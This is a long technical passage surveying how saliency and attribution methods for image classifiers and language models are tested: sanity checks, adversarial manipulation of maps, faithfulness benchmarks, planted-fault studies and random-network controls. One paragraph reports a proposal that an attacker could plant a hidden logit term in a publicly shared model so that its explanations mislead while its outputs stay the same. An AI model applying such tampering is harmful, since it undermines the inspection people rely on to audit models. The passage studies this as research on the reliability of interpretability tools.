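The gradient of each logit, however, changes by $\partial g/\partial x$. Since $g$ can be any function, the gradient map can look like anything.

Suppose a classifier has the logits $S_{\text{cat}} = 2x_1$ and $S_{\text{dog}} = x_2$. Adding $g = -2x_1 + 10x_2$ to both gives $S_{\text{cat}} = 10x_2$ and $S_{\text{dog}} = -2x_1 + 11x_2$. Their difference is still $2x_1 - x_2$, so the probabilities don't change. But the gradient of the cat logit changes from $(2, 0)$ to $(0, 10)$, so the gradient map now marks only the second feature instead of only the first.

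In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) made such a change to the 19-layer network VGG19. They summed the activations in the top left cell of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. In their examples, the GradCAM maps of the logits then concentrated on the upper left corner, whether the target was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog, while the maps of the probabilities did not change.

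With the standard GradCAM formula, the added term would brighten every region with high total activation rather than single out the corner, because the formula averages the gradients over all positions before it weights the feature maps. The corner effect probably comes from a variant that keeps the gradients separate by position. In both cases, the added term changes the map without changing the classification.

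Lerma and Lucas distinguish this effect from a network that has learned a spurious cue. If a network recognizes horses by a watermark in the photographs, a map that marks the watermark is correct and reveals a fault in the network. In the altered VGG19, the corner has no special influence on the classification, so the map suggests a fault that does not exist.

More training would not remove the added term, because the training loss depends on the logits only through the probabilities, which $g$ does not change. Lerma and Lucas suggest that someone could plant such a term in a model in a public repository, where the unchanged outputs would make it hard to notice.

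The argument also limits what we can conclude from the gradient map passing the weight randomization test. Randomizing the weights changes both the differences between the logits and whatever the logits have in common. In principle, the change in the map could come entirely from the common part, which doesn't affect the predicted class.

Explaining the probability instead of the logit removes the common part, but the map then also reflects the scores of the other classes. In addition, the gradient of the loss is close to zero for a confident prediction, so small irregularities can dominate it. Srinivas and Fleuret show how large the effect can be by adding a rapid wave, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$, to the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the wave changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change each entry of its gradient by up to 10.

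Another option is to explain the difference between two logits, that is, why the network favoured "cat" over "dog". Subtracting the logits cancels $g$, so in the example the gradient of the difference is $(2, -1)$ before and after the change.

Logit gradients in ordinary networks nevertheless tend to highlight sensible regions. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because $\exp S_c(x)$ can be read as an unnormalized probability of the image $x$ given the class $c$, so the logit gradient points towards images that are more typical of the class. They trained versions of ResNet-18 on small colour photographs to make this implicit model of the images better or worse, and the gradient maps became clearer or noisier accordingly.

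When the gradients of each version were used to decide which pixels an ordinary ResNet-18 could do without, gradients from the versions with a better model of the images were more accurate than the ResNet-18's own. Some of a gradient map's appeal may therefore come from what it shows about the images rather than about the classifier's decision.

Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for interpretability at all. The softmax argument does not support going that far, because it proves that $g$ could be anything, not that ordinary training makes $g$ large. It does show that a map of a logit is not necessarily a map of the classification. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists the error of measuring a different quantity from the one a claim is about separately from statistical noise.

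### Small changes to the image

Other experiments keep the network fixed and alter the image slightly. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) used 512 ImageNet photographs that a small network, SqueezeNet, classified correctly. They randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 255. The predicted class stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels were still among the top 1,000. This held for the gradient, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients.

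The overlap makes the damage look somewhat worse than it is. Ghorbani and colleagues report that random changes disturbed mainly the local detail of the maps and left their overall shape largely intact. Deliberately chosen changes of the same size did more damage. In one example, such a change moved the highlight from a trailer truck to a cloud above it, though the network still classified the image as "trailer truck". Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

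Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the whole map. They searched for an altered image $x'$ that minimizes

$$\lVert E(x') - E_{\text{target}}\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert f(x') - f(x)\rVert^2$$

The first term penalizes differences between the map and the target, the second penalizes changes in the network's output, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. They attacked six methods on VGG-16, using 100 images for each. The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets, and one altered photograph of a dog produced a map of a cat. Every predicted class stayed the same, and the median change in the output was about 0.001.

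The six methods included Guided Backpropagation and LRP with the $z^+$-rule, so a map that barely changes with the upper layers' weights can still change sharply with the image. They also included PatternAttribution, which had passed the test with the cat-shaped input shift.

### Unstable methods and unstable models

A map can be fragile even when the attribution method is working correctly. For example, the function $f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $|x|$. Its output is the same at $x = -0.01$ and $x = 0.01$, but its gradient is correctly −1 at the first point and 1 at the second. Ghorbani and colleagues explain their own results the same way, saying that the gradient accurately measures the network's sensitivity at each image and that the sensitivity changed.

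Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same effect geometrically. All images with a given output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient a long way. For smooth networks, they proved that the change in the direction of the gradient is at most

$$|\lambda_{\max}|\; d(x, x')$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature nearby and $d$ is the distance between the images along the surface. ReLU networks have kinks, where the curvature has no limit. Replacing each ReLU with a smooth approximation when computing the map brought the original maps back, and SmoothGrad had a similar effect at a higher computing cost.

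*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats manipulation as a sign that the network's behaviour does not determine the explanation, because the answer stays the same while the map changes. This is convincing if the map is meant to explain only the answer, but less so for the gradient, which describes how the output would respond to small changes in the input. Those responses differ between the two images even though the output does not.

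The two sources of instability can be separated by varying one at a time. If the map changes from run to run while the network and the image stay fixed, the method is unstable. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) found in *SAM* that LIME, which scores image regions by hiding random sets of them, could produce a different map when only the random seed changed. Maps from other methods changed with settings that users often choose arbitrarily, such as the radius of a blur.

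Much of the instability in a saliency map can come from the network rather than the attribution method. Bansal and colleagues compared ordinary classifiers with versions trained to withstand small adversarial changes to the image. They added random noise to 1,735 photographs and measured the rank correlation between the gradient maps before and after. The average correlation was about 36 times higher for the robust classifiers. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the average for the ordinary classifiers was at most about 0.03. The gradient formula was the same throughout, so the difference must come from the networks.

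The robust networks were also less accurate (56.3% against 75.6% for ResNet-50). Smoothing the map has a different drawback: it can make a method more stable by discarding differences between networks that a map ought to show. Bansal and colleagues compared the maps of the ordinary ResNet-50 with the gradient maps of its robust version, which has different weights and behaves differently. The average SSIM was 0.239 when both maps were gradients, but 0.377 when the ordinary network's map came from Guided Backpropagation. SmoothGrad also raised the similarity, and more samples raised it further.

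### Explanation as what would happen under intervention

Whether a map should change depends on what it is supposed to explain. The philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation in *Making Things Happen* (2003) can make this precise. On this account, explaining why a variable $Y$ has its actual value requires a generalization that links $Y$ to another variable $X$. The generalization must give the right value of $Y$ for the actual $X$ and correctly describe at least one case in which an intervention that sets $X$ to a different value changes $Y$. An intervention on $X$ can affect $Y$ only through $X$.

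Woodward (1997) also required explanatory relations to be invariant, meaning that they stay the same while various other things change. A saliency map summarizes how the network's output $Y$ depends on its input $X$. The map should change if the network would respond differently to the interventions being considered, and otherwise stay the same.

Several writers have applied this account to neural networks. *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* (2018) gives the example of a network that recognized a pedestrian "because it saw a head". This explanation implies that removing the head from the image would have changed the probability of detecting a pedestrian. The paper objects that LRP and similar methods do not identify any such consequence. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) uses Woodward's account to criticize explanations that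 consist of a single altered input that produces a different output. Such an example shows that the output can change, but it does not give the general relation.

The account also applies inside a network. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses Woodward's definition, under which $X$ directly causes $Y$ if some intervention on $X$ would change $Y$ while all other variables stay fixed. Setting one hidden unit of networks A and B to 1.5 was an intervention of this kind. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simpler model that answers a chosen set of questions about the network, including questions about interventions. Whoever proposes an explanation must then say which questions it covers.

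Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, disputes the causal reading and argues that machine learning systems are best understood as mathematical objects, which have no causes. The tests described here do not depend on which view is right. Changing an input from 3 to 4 and recomputing the output gives the same result whether one regards it as an intervention or as evaluating a function at another point.

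Sarpong and Commey raise a more practical difficulty, that people mistake attributions for causal effects in the world. Changing a pixel is an intervention on the network, and the gradient correctly describes the effect of a very small change. But treating the part of the body shown at that pixel would not necessarily change the patient's illness.

The table applies the principle to four changes. Each column is a different thing that a method might explain.

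| Change to the network | Dependence of the probabilities on the input | Dependence of a logit on the input | Effect of a hidden unit on the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying one ReLU layer by $c$ and dividing the next by $c$ | Same | Same | Same, once the unit's values are rescaled |
| Rearranging the inside, as from A to B | Same | Same | Can differ |
| Adding one function to every logit | Same | Differs | Same |
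| Randomizing the output layer | Differs | Differs | Differs |

An explanation should stay the same wherever the table is marked "same". It need not always change when the function does, because a map has only one number per pixel and cannot record every difference between two functions. For example, $3x$ and $x^3$ both have a gradient of 3 at $x = 1$. Their gradient maps are rightly the same there, because a tiny change in $x$ has the same effect on both, even though the functions equal 6 and 8 at $x = 2$.

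## Whether passing predicts a useful map

A map can change exactly when it should and still mark the wrong pixels. To check whether it marks the right ones, researchers usually alter the pixels with the highest scores and measure how much the network's output changes. The methods that do best on these faithfulness tests often differ from those that do best on the weight randomization test.

### The conflict over Guided Backpropagation

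Binder and colleagues found such a conflict when they blurred the 30 regions of each image with the highest average scores. The regions were 8 or 15 pixels wide, and 30 of the larger ones cover at most about 13% of a 224 by 224 image. Binder and colleagues ran this faithfulness test and the weight test on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, using the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set.

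Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient methods on the blurring test but lost to them on the weight-randomization test. Part of the conflict is explained by SSIM's bias toward noisy maps and by the limits on how much a faithful map should change when weights are randomized. The blurring test may also be biased, because blurring greatly alters a region full of edges but hardly changes a patch of clear sky. Guided Backpropagation marks edges, so it tends to pick the regions that blurring alters most. An edge detector might do well for the same reason, but the comparison did not include one.

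Averaging the scores within a region could also hurt methods that keep the signs. Two pixels with scores of 5 and −5 average 0, so they rank below two pixels with scores of 1.

Binder and colleagues accept that faithfulness tests are imperfect, because partly blurred images are unrealistic and replacing parts of the image with something other than blur would change the results. But they point out that these tests at least examine the trained model itself.

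### Removing pixels and retraining

Removing part of an image may lower a network's output because the network has lost evidence or because it wasn't trained on images with missing parts. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tried to separate the two causes with a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). They replaced the highest-scored pixels of every training and test image with the average colour, then trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch. If the new network does badly, the missing pixels held information that the rest of the image lacks. They trained five networks for each setting on ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes).

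When a random 90% of the pixels were removed, the original ImageNet network classified only 0.5% of images correctly. A network retrained on such images classified 63.5% correctly, compared with 76.7% for full images. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore occurred because it had not been trained on images with missing pixels.

Removing the 90% of pixels ranked highest by a standard attribution method lowered ImageNet accuracy less than removing pixels at random. Accuracy was 66.8% with the gradient, 68.2% with Integrated Gradients and 70.4% with Guided Backpropagation. An edge detector, which ignores the network, lowered accuracy more than all three, to 65.9%. VarGrad, which scores each pixel by how much its gradient varies across noisy copies of the image, lowered it to 10.4%.

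Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, keeping only the highest-scored pixels. The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy in per cent. With full images, accuracy was 66.7% on Birdsnap and 84.5% on Food 101.

| Ranking | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, only top 10% kept | Food 101, top 90% removed | Food 101, only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.1 | 37.2 | 68.4 | 68.1 |
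| Edge detector | 44.3 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 69.1 |
| Gradient | 56.1 | 57.5 | 78.4 | 78.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.3 | 62.6 | 80.9 | 82.4 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 59.8 | 62.6 | 75.7 | 77.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0 | 64.6 | 83.1 | 83.3 |
| VarGrad | 9.2 | 55.0 | 15.7 | 74.2 |

Hooker and colleagues conclude that the basic methods are no better than random guessing, but much of this result comes from the signs of the scores. Removing the top 90% of pixels leaves the bottom 10%, which in a signed ranking are the pixels with the most negative scores. For the gradient on Birdsnap, keeping the bottom tenth gives almost the same accuracy as keeping the top tenth (56.1% and 57.5%), and both do far better than keeping a random tenth. The gradient seems to find informative pixels but rank them at both ends. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores before ranking, all three basic methods did slightly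 better than random.

People mostly look at the brightest parts of a map, so removing only the top 10% is closer to ordinary use. Hooker and colleagues write that the basic methods do worse than random removal at every level, but their figures show an exception at 10%. On Birdsnap, accuracy fell to 58.5% for Guided Backpropagation, against 60.1% for random removal, 62.1% for the gradient and 64.8% for Integrated Gradients. Guided Backpropagation, which fails the weight test, therefore did best, as it did in the blurring test.

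VarGrad did even better on Birdsnap when it measured the variation among Guided Backpropagation maps instead of gradients, cutting accuracy to 5.2%. If the upper layers' weights do not affect those maps, they cannot affect the variation among them, so the best ranking on this dataset came from a method that should fail the weight test at the upper layers. SmoothGrad, whose maps changed substantially in the 2018 label test, did worst on both datasets in the table.

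ROAR has biases too. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. For example, if a method removes the pixels along a bird's outline, the bird's shape is still visible from the gaps.

Smooth maps also seem to have an advantage. A network can fill in a single missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a whole missing patch. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), which used small colour photographs, removing the pixels ranked highest by Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation didn't reduce accuracy much until 70% were gone. GradCAM did much better, and another method matched it after that method's maps were smoothed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes a persistent "blurriness bias"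 in the test.

A more basic difficulty is that ROAR judges a map of one network by training another. Suppose $z$ determines the label, $\eta$ is noise, and an input has three features:

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = -z + \eta, \qquad x_3 = \eta$$

A network that has learned $x_1 - x_3 = z$ relies on $x_3$ to cancel the noise, so a correct map must mark $x_3$. But a network retrained without $x_3$ can use $x_1 - x_2 = 2z$ with no loss of accuracy, so ROAR would count the correct map as a mistake. ROAR measures how much information the data lose when features are removed, which can differ from what the original network used.

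### How the replacement changes the ranking

If faithfulness tests measured one underlying quality, they should at least agree with one another. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, checked this on a network that classified 86% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Their main measure was the average fall in the output $f$ over $L$ replacements:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=1}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Big\rangle$$

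Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image with $k$ pixels replaced, and the brackets mean an average over images. A good map should give a high value when the highest-scored pixels are replaced first and a low value when the lowest-scored pixels are replaced first.

Gradient times input ranked first when Tomsett and colleagues replaced pixels with the average colour, but SHAP, a method that approximates Shapley values, ranked first when they used random colours. When they replaced the lowest-scored pixels first, the order of the methods reversed and an edge detector was among the best. An edge detector gives low scores to large patches of even colour, and replacing those removes little useful information.

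The rankings also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured their consistency using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the methods rank in the same order on every image and 0 if the orders are random. The highest value was 0.48, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. A method's average score is therefore a poor guide to whether its map of a particular X-ray is good.

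For SHAP, the two versions of AOPC had a correlation of 0.77 across images, which is a bad sign because a good map should score high on one and low on the other. Both scores may largely reflect how easily perturbing an image changes the model's output, regardless of which pixels are perturbed first.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) shows that the choice of replacement matters even for a linear model. With weights $(1, 2)$ and input $(6, 1)$, the output is 8. The table shows the output after changing one feature.

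| Feature changed first | Output after setting it to 0 | Output after lowering it by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2 | 7.5 |
| $x_2$ | 6 | 7 |

If the replacement is zero, the output falls fastest when $x_1$ goes first, which is the order that gradient times input gives. If the replacement is a small reduction, it falls fastest when $x_2$ goes first, as the gradient would have it. Picard and colleagues prove a general version. With zeros, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and RISE get the best possible score, and with added noise the gradient and SmoothGrad do. (The noise in their statement is never negative, so it would raise the output of a model with positive weights. The result needs noise that lowers the output, as in the table.)

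They also compared more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50 and again found that the methods' ranking depended heavily on what replaced the pixels. The reverse procedure, which starts from a fully replaced image and restores the highest-scored pixels first, ranked the methods more consistently. But about 80% of its score came from images unlike anything in the network's training data.

Filling the gaps with realistic content does not solve the problem, because it can put the evidence back. If a network recognizes a husky by the snow behind it, an image generator will fill the missing snow with more snow. In general, replacements that removed more information also made the images less natural. Picard and colleagues reduced this trade-off by computing, for each network, a replacement image that produces no activity just before the output layer.

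None of this rescues the gradient methods, but it does mean that one test with blurred patches cannot settle which methods are right.

### Finding a planted fault

Another approach is to train a network with a known fault and see whether the maps reveal it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on images of birds pasted onto sky and dogs pasted onto bamboo forest. The network classified the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy, so it had learned them. The team then compared each method's maps with a mask that put all the importance on the background.

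Methods that passed the weight-randomization test did not clearly match the mask better than methods that failed. The structural similarity (SSIM) between map and mask was 0.70 for Integrated Gradients, 0.62 for the gradient and 0.58 for Guided Backpropagation. A preset mix of LRP rules scored 0.69, although its maps had barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the upper layers of VGG-16.

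VarGrad scored only 0.075 with this mask, but it had the highest score, 0.98, with a mask that weighted the background by the method's own map of the scene without the animal. The second score may be high because two nearly blank maps have a high SSIM.

Adebayo and colleagues also flipped 10% of the training labels. For every method, the map of a mislabelled training image closely resembled the map from a network that had learned the correct label, with SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99. No method's maps clearly showed that a label was wrong, whether or not the method had passed the weight test.

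Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) made the most direct comparison in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of one age group, so that the network learned to associate the tag with that group. They counted a network as faulty if adding the tag to other X-rays switched its answer to that group more than 85% of the time. A sound network switched less than 10% of the time. The table gives SSIM values for the bone-age task.

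| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network, tagged image: map and a mask of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network, tagged image: map and the same mask | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Untagged image: the two networks' maps | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

Guided Backpropagation marked the tag most clearly in both the faulty network and the sound one. The tag had little influence in the sound network, and Guided Backpropagation probably marked it there because its maps copy sharp outlines. The gap between the first two rows matters to someone looking for the fault. It is 0.20 for Guided Backpropagation, about the same as for Integrated Gradients (0.21) and larger than for the gradient (0.09). On the study's other two tasks, knee X-rays and dog breeds, Guided Backpropagation had the largest gap of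 the four methods.

SSIM gaps are a rough measure, but nothing here suggests that failing the weight-randomization test made the method worse at finding a known tag. Its maps depend on the lower layers, and training on tagged images can change those layers too.

The third row represents an engineer who does not know about the tag and looks only at untagged images. A high value means that the faulty network's maps look much like the sound network's, so Guided Backpropagation, which has the highest value, gives the least warning. The lower values of the other methods are also weak evidence of a fault, because the maps of two separately trained networks will differ anyway, and noise lowers SSIM further. A correct map of an untagged image cannot mark a tag that isn't there. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably exposes a fault the user does not already suspect. When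 the fault was reliance on a blurred background, the methods struggled even if the user knew what to look for.

### What people did with the maps

Chaszczewicz points out that even a perfect measure of faithfulness would not be enough if people draw the wrong conclusions from the maps. The 2020 study asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw the images, the predicted breeds and the maps, and rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

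| Median rating | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Model trained with misleading backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Model trained on some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The gradient and SmoothGrad maps seem to have helped participants spot the model trained on misleading backgrounds, though some still recommended it. With Integrated Gradients, that model got the same median rating as the sound one. Participants firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, but mainly because it predicted the wrong breeds.

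Participants also rejected a model whose top layer had random weights, and again hardly any of them cited the saliency map as a reason. The model-randomization test imitates this fault, but people could spot it without a map because the model's answers were nonsense. They might need the map more on a task where they cannot judge the answers.

The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, others saw a list of the training images that most influenced the prediction, and others saw results from TCAV, which measures how much a user-chosen concept, such as stripes, affects the prediction of a class. A control group saw only the model's predictions. In half of the conditions, participants were warned that the model might rely on a misleading signal.

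| Median rating | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

SmoothGrad made people less favorable toward the faulty model but left them undecided about it. The only group that rejected the model was given both a warning and TCAV.

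Neither study shows whether people do better with methods that pass the weight test, because no participant saw a map from a method that fails it. Adebayo and colleagues used randomization results to help choose the three methods for the 2020 study, and SmoothGrad was the only attribution method in the 2022 study. An experiment could test this by giving one group Guided Backpropagation maps and another group gradient maps of the same faulty models.

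### The same scores for opposite behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that attribution methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at some questions about a model's behaviour. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline, and linear if its scores for the sum of two functions equal the sum of its scores for each. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the possible models are varied enough to include some that have the same scores but behave differently near the input, a condition neural networks easily meet.

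Two functions of a single feature show the problem:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\text{ReLU}(x - 1.5)$$

| | $f$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the baseline, $x = 0$ | 0 | 0 |
| Output at the input, $x = 2$ | 2 | 2 |
| Score from any complete method | 2 | 2 |
| Output at $x = 2.1$ | 2.1 | 1.8 |

Both functions get a score of 2, but a small increase in $x$ raises $f$ and lowers $g$. Suppose someone who sees a score of 2 says "an increase would raise the output" with probability $p$. They are right about $f$ with probability $p$ and about $g$ with probability $1 - p$, so no rule based on the score alone can be right more than half the time for both functions.

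Linearity extends the example to networks with many inputs. Let $w(x_1) = g(x_1) - f(x_1)$, which is zero at both the baseline and the input, and add $w$ to the output of any network. Each feature's score then changes by its score for $w$ alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP assign zero to features that $w$ does not depend on, so by completeness the score of $w$ for $x_1$ is also zero. Every score stays the same, although the slope of the output in $x_1$ has dropped by 3.

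The weight test cannot detect this weakness. New random weights would normally change the score of 2 for either function, so a method can pass the test on both functions and still be unable to distinguish them.

Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once. This description is broader than the result, which concerns complete and linear methods. The gradient, for example, is not complete, and it distinguishes the two functions, with slopes of 1 and −2. But the slope of −2 does not show that $g$ rose by 2 between the baseline and the input.

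The theorem also doesn't establish how often trained networks behave like $g$. Its practical lesson is to decide on the question first and then, where possible, answer it by running the model, which here means computing the output at 2.1.

### Passing by design

Sanity checks influence how people design new methods, as well as which existing ones they choose. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, Gupta and Arora (2019) noticed that gradient-times-input maps of a handwritten 3 showed the 3 no matter which class they explained. To fix this, they make the classes compete for each pixel. The chosen class keeps a positive score only if no other class scores the pixel higher, and a negative score only if no other class scores it lower. Otherwise, the method sets the pixel's score to zero.

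This almost guarantees that the map changes under randomization. If the scores of $k$ classes at a pixel are random and independent, the chosen class keeps the pixel with probability about $2/k$. (Gupta and Arora give $1/k$, which counts only one of the two ways a class can keep a pixel.) With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the chosen class keeps about 0.2% of the pixels. On VGG-19, the map went almost blank when Gupta and Arora randomized any layer.

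That doesn't show whether the map of the trained network has become more accurate. Gupta and Arora describe their maps only as comparable in quality to those of gradient times input. Competition can also remove good evidence. Suppose a network without biases gives two pixels the following scores.

| Class | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

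The network predicts A by a wide margin because both pixels strongly support A. But B has the highest score at the first pixel and C at the second, so the competitive map for A is blank. Subtracting B's scores from A's would be more useful. It gives −1 and 4, which add up to A's lead of 3 over B.

Gupta and Arora argue that competition is mild in a trained network. If each class concentrates its scores on 20% of the pixels, two classes should compete for only about 4% of all pixels. With 999 other classes, however, nearly every pixel that matters to the chosen class will also matter to at least one of them.

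Passing the weight test is necessary if a map is supposed to explain what particular weights do, because a map that ignores those weights cannot explain them. But passing is not sufficient. For example, a method could shuffle the pixels of a fixed picture of a bird, using the network's weights to seed the random-number generator. Changing any single weight would reshuffle the whole map, so the method would pass every version of the test, even though the map contains no information about the input image or how the network processed it.

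An invariance test would catch this version, because rescaling two ReLU layers without changing the output would reshuffle the map. But the designer could seed the generator with the network's class scores for the image. Barring rounding errors, rescaling would then leave the map unchanged, while randomizing the weights would still reshuffle it. Tomsett and colleagues mention a similar loophole in the mathematical axioms for attribution, where giving every pixel the same score satisfies several of them.

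A faithfulness test could show that the shuffled bird is a poor map, because its highest scores fall in random places. Whether it does depends on the test. In ROAR with 90% of the pixels removed, the shuffled bird should do about as well as a random ranking, and a random ranking beat the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation on all three datasets.

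## Random networks as controls for probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits

Many newer interpretability methods examine the activations inside a network and produce an accuracy score, a list of concepts or a diagram of connected parts instead of a saliency map. A network with random weights is a useful control for these methods too, but it has to be used differently. A saliency method fails the weight randomization test if its map stays the same. Most of the newer methods fit something to each network from scratch, so their output nearly always changes with the weights, and the change proves little. It is better to test whether the method finds more in the trained network than in a random one.

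### The dead salmon

In 2009, the neuroscientists Bennett, Miller and Wolford put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, 1,000 tests on noise produce about 50 false positives.

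*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* deliberately repeats this mistake using a BERT model with random weights. The model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and some components of its activations correlated "significantly" with whether the review was positive. A standard correction for multiple tests would remove those findings, but not the harder cases, where a random network also produces a result far above chance.

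### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network learned to compute it. The information may have been easy to read from the input, or the probe may have learned the task from its training examples. Studies from 2018 and 2019 found that probes could be surprisingly accurate even when the embeddings, the vectors that represent words, were randomized.

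Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can learn a task by itself. They gave each word an arbitrary label, so that "dog" might always belong to class 7 and "runs" to class 2. No network could have learned these labels from language, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing which word has which label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. Suppose one probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on the control, while a simpler one scores 96% and 70%. The simpler probe is slightly less accurate but much more selective (26 points against 5), so its result is better evidence about the network.

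The control task measures how much a probe can memorize. Finding out what training contributed requires changing the network, which the control task does not do.

### A significance test with random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a Monte Carlo test, which estimates a probability from repeated random draws:

1. Choose a statistic $T$ that measures how well the method did, such as a probe's accuracy on sentences it has not seen.
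2. Run the method on the trained network and record the result, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
3. Create $B$ networks with the same architecture and random weights. Run the whole method on each, which includes training a new probe, and record $T^{(1)}, \dots, T^{(B)}$.
4. Count the random networks that did at least as well as the trained one, and compute

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

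If $B = 100$ and three random networks do at least as well, $\hat p = 4/101$, or about 0.04.

If the trained network were just another draw from the random ones, its score would be equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking, so $\hat p$ would be 0.05 or lower at most 5% of the time. This is true for any $B$, but $\hat p$ can never be smaller than $1/(B+1)$, so getting below 0.05 requires at least 20 random networks.

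The paper applied the test to BERT with 100 random networks. In one experiment, linear probes predicted whether film reviews were positive from the average activation over each text. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks, although the later layers showed a rising trend. A weak test can also produce this result. Each probe had 768 inputs and was trained on 900 examples, so it may have fitted a good deal of noise in both kinds of network.

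For parts of speech, by contrast, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on random networks. Most words have a usual part of speech, so a probe can often guess the answer by recognizing the word, which it can still do when the layers are random.

Testing each of BERT's 12 layers at the 0.05 level brings back the multiple-comparisons problem from the dead salmon study. A Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.0042 here. With 100 random networks, the p-value cannot fall below 0.0099, so the part-of-speech result would need at least 239 random networks to survive the correction. Using each network's best accuracy across all its layers as the statistic takes less computation, because it leaves a single test.

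A third experiment used Pythia-160m, a small language model, and probes that predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random networks kept the trained embeddings, which alone explained about 45% of the variance in location ($R^2 \approx 0.45$). After the embeddings passed through all the random layers, they still explained about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. By the end of the network their lead was about 25 standard deviations, but it was that large only because the random networks' scores varied so little. The gain in $R^2$ matters more for the claim that the network builds a map of the world, and most of the geographic information was already in the embeddings.

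### What each control holds fixed

Full randomization is only one possible null model. The table lists the main alternatives and what a researcher can conclude when the original result beats each one.

| Control | What stays the same | What a better original result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights everywhere | Architecture and inputs | Training added something |
| Random weights except in the embeddings | Also the learned vector of each token | The layers after the embeddings added something |
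| Random weights in one block | The rest of the trained network | The learned weights of that block matter |
| Random rotation of the activations | All lengths and angles between activation vectors | The result depends on particular units or directions |
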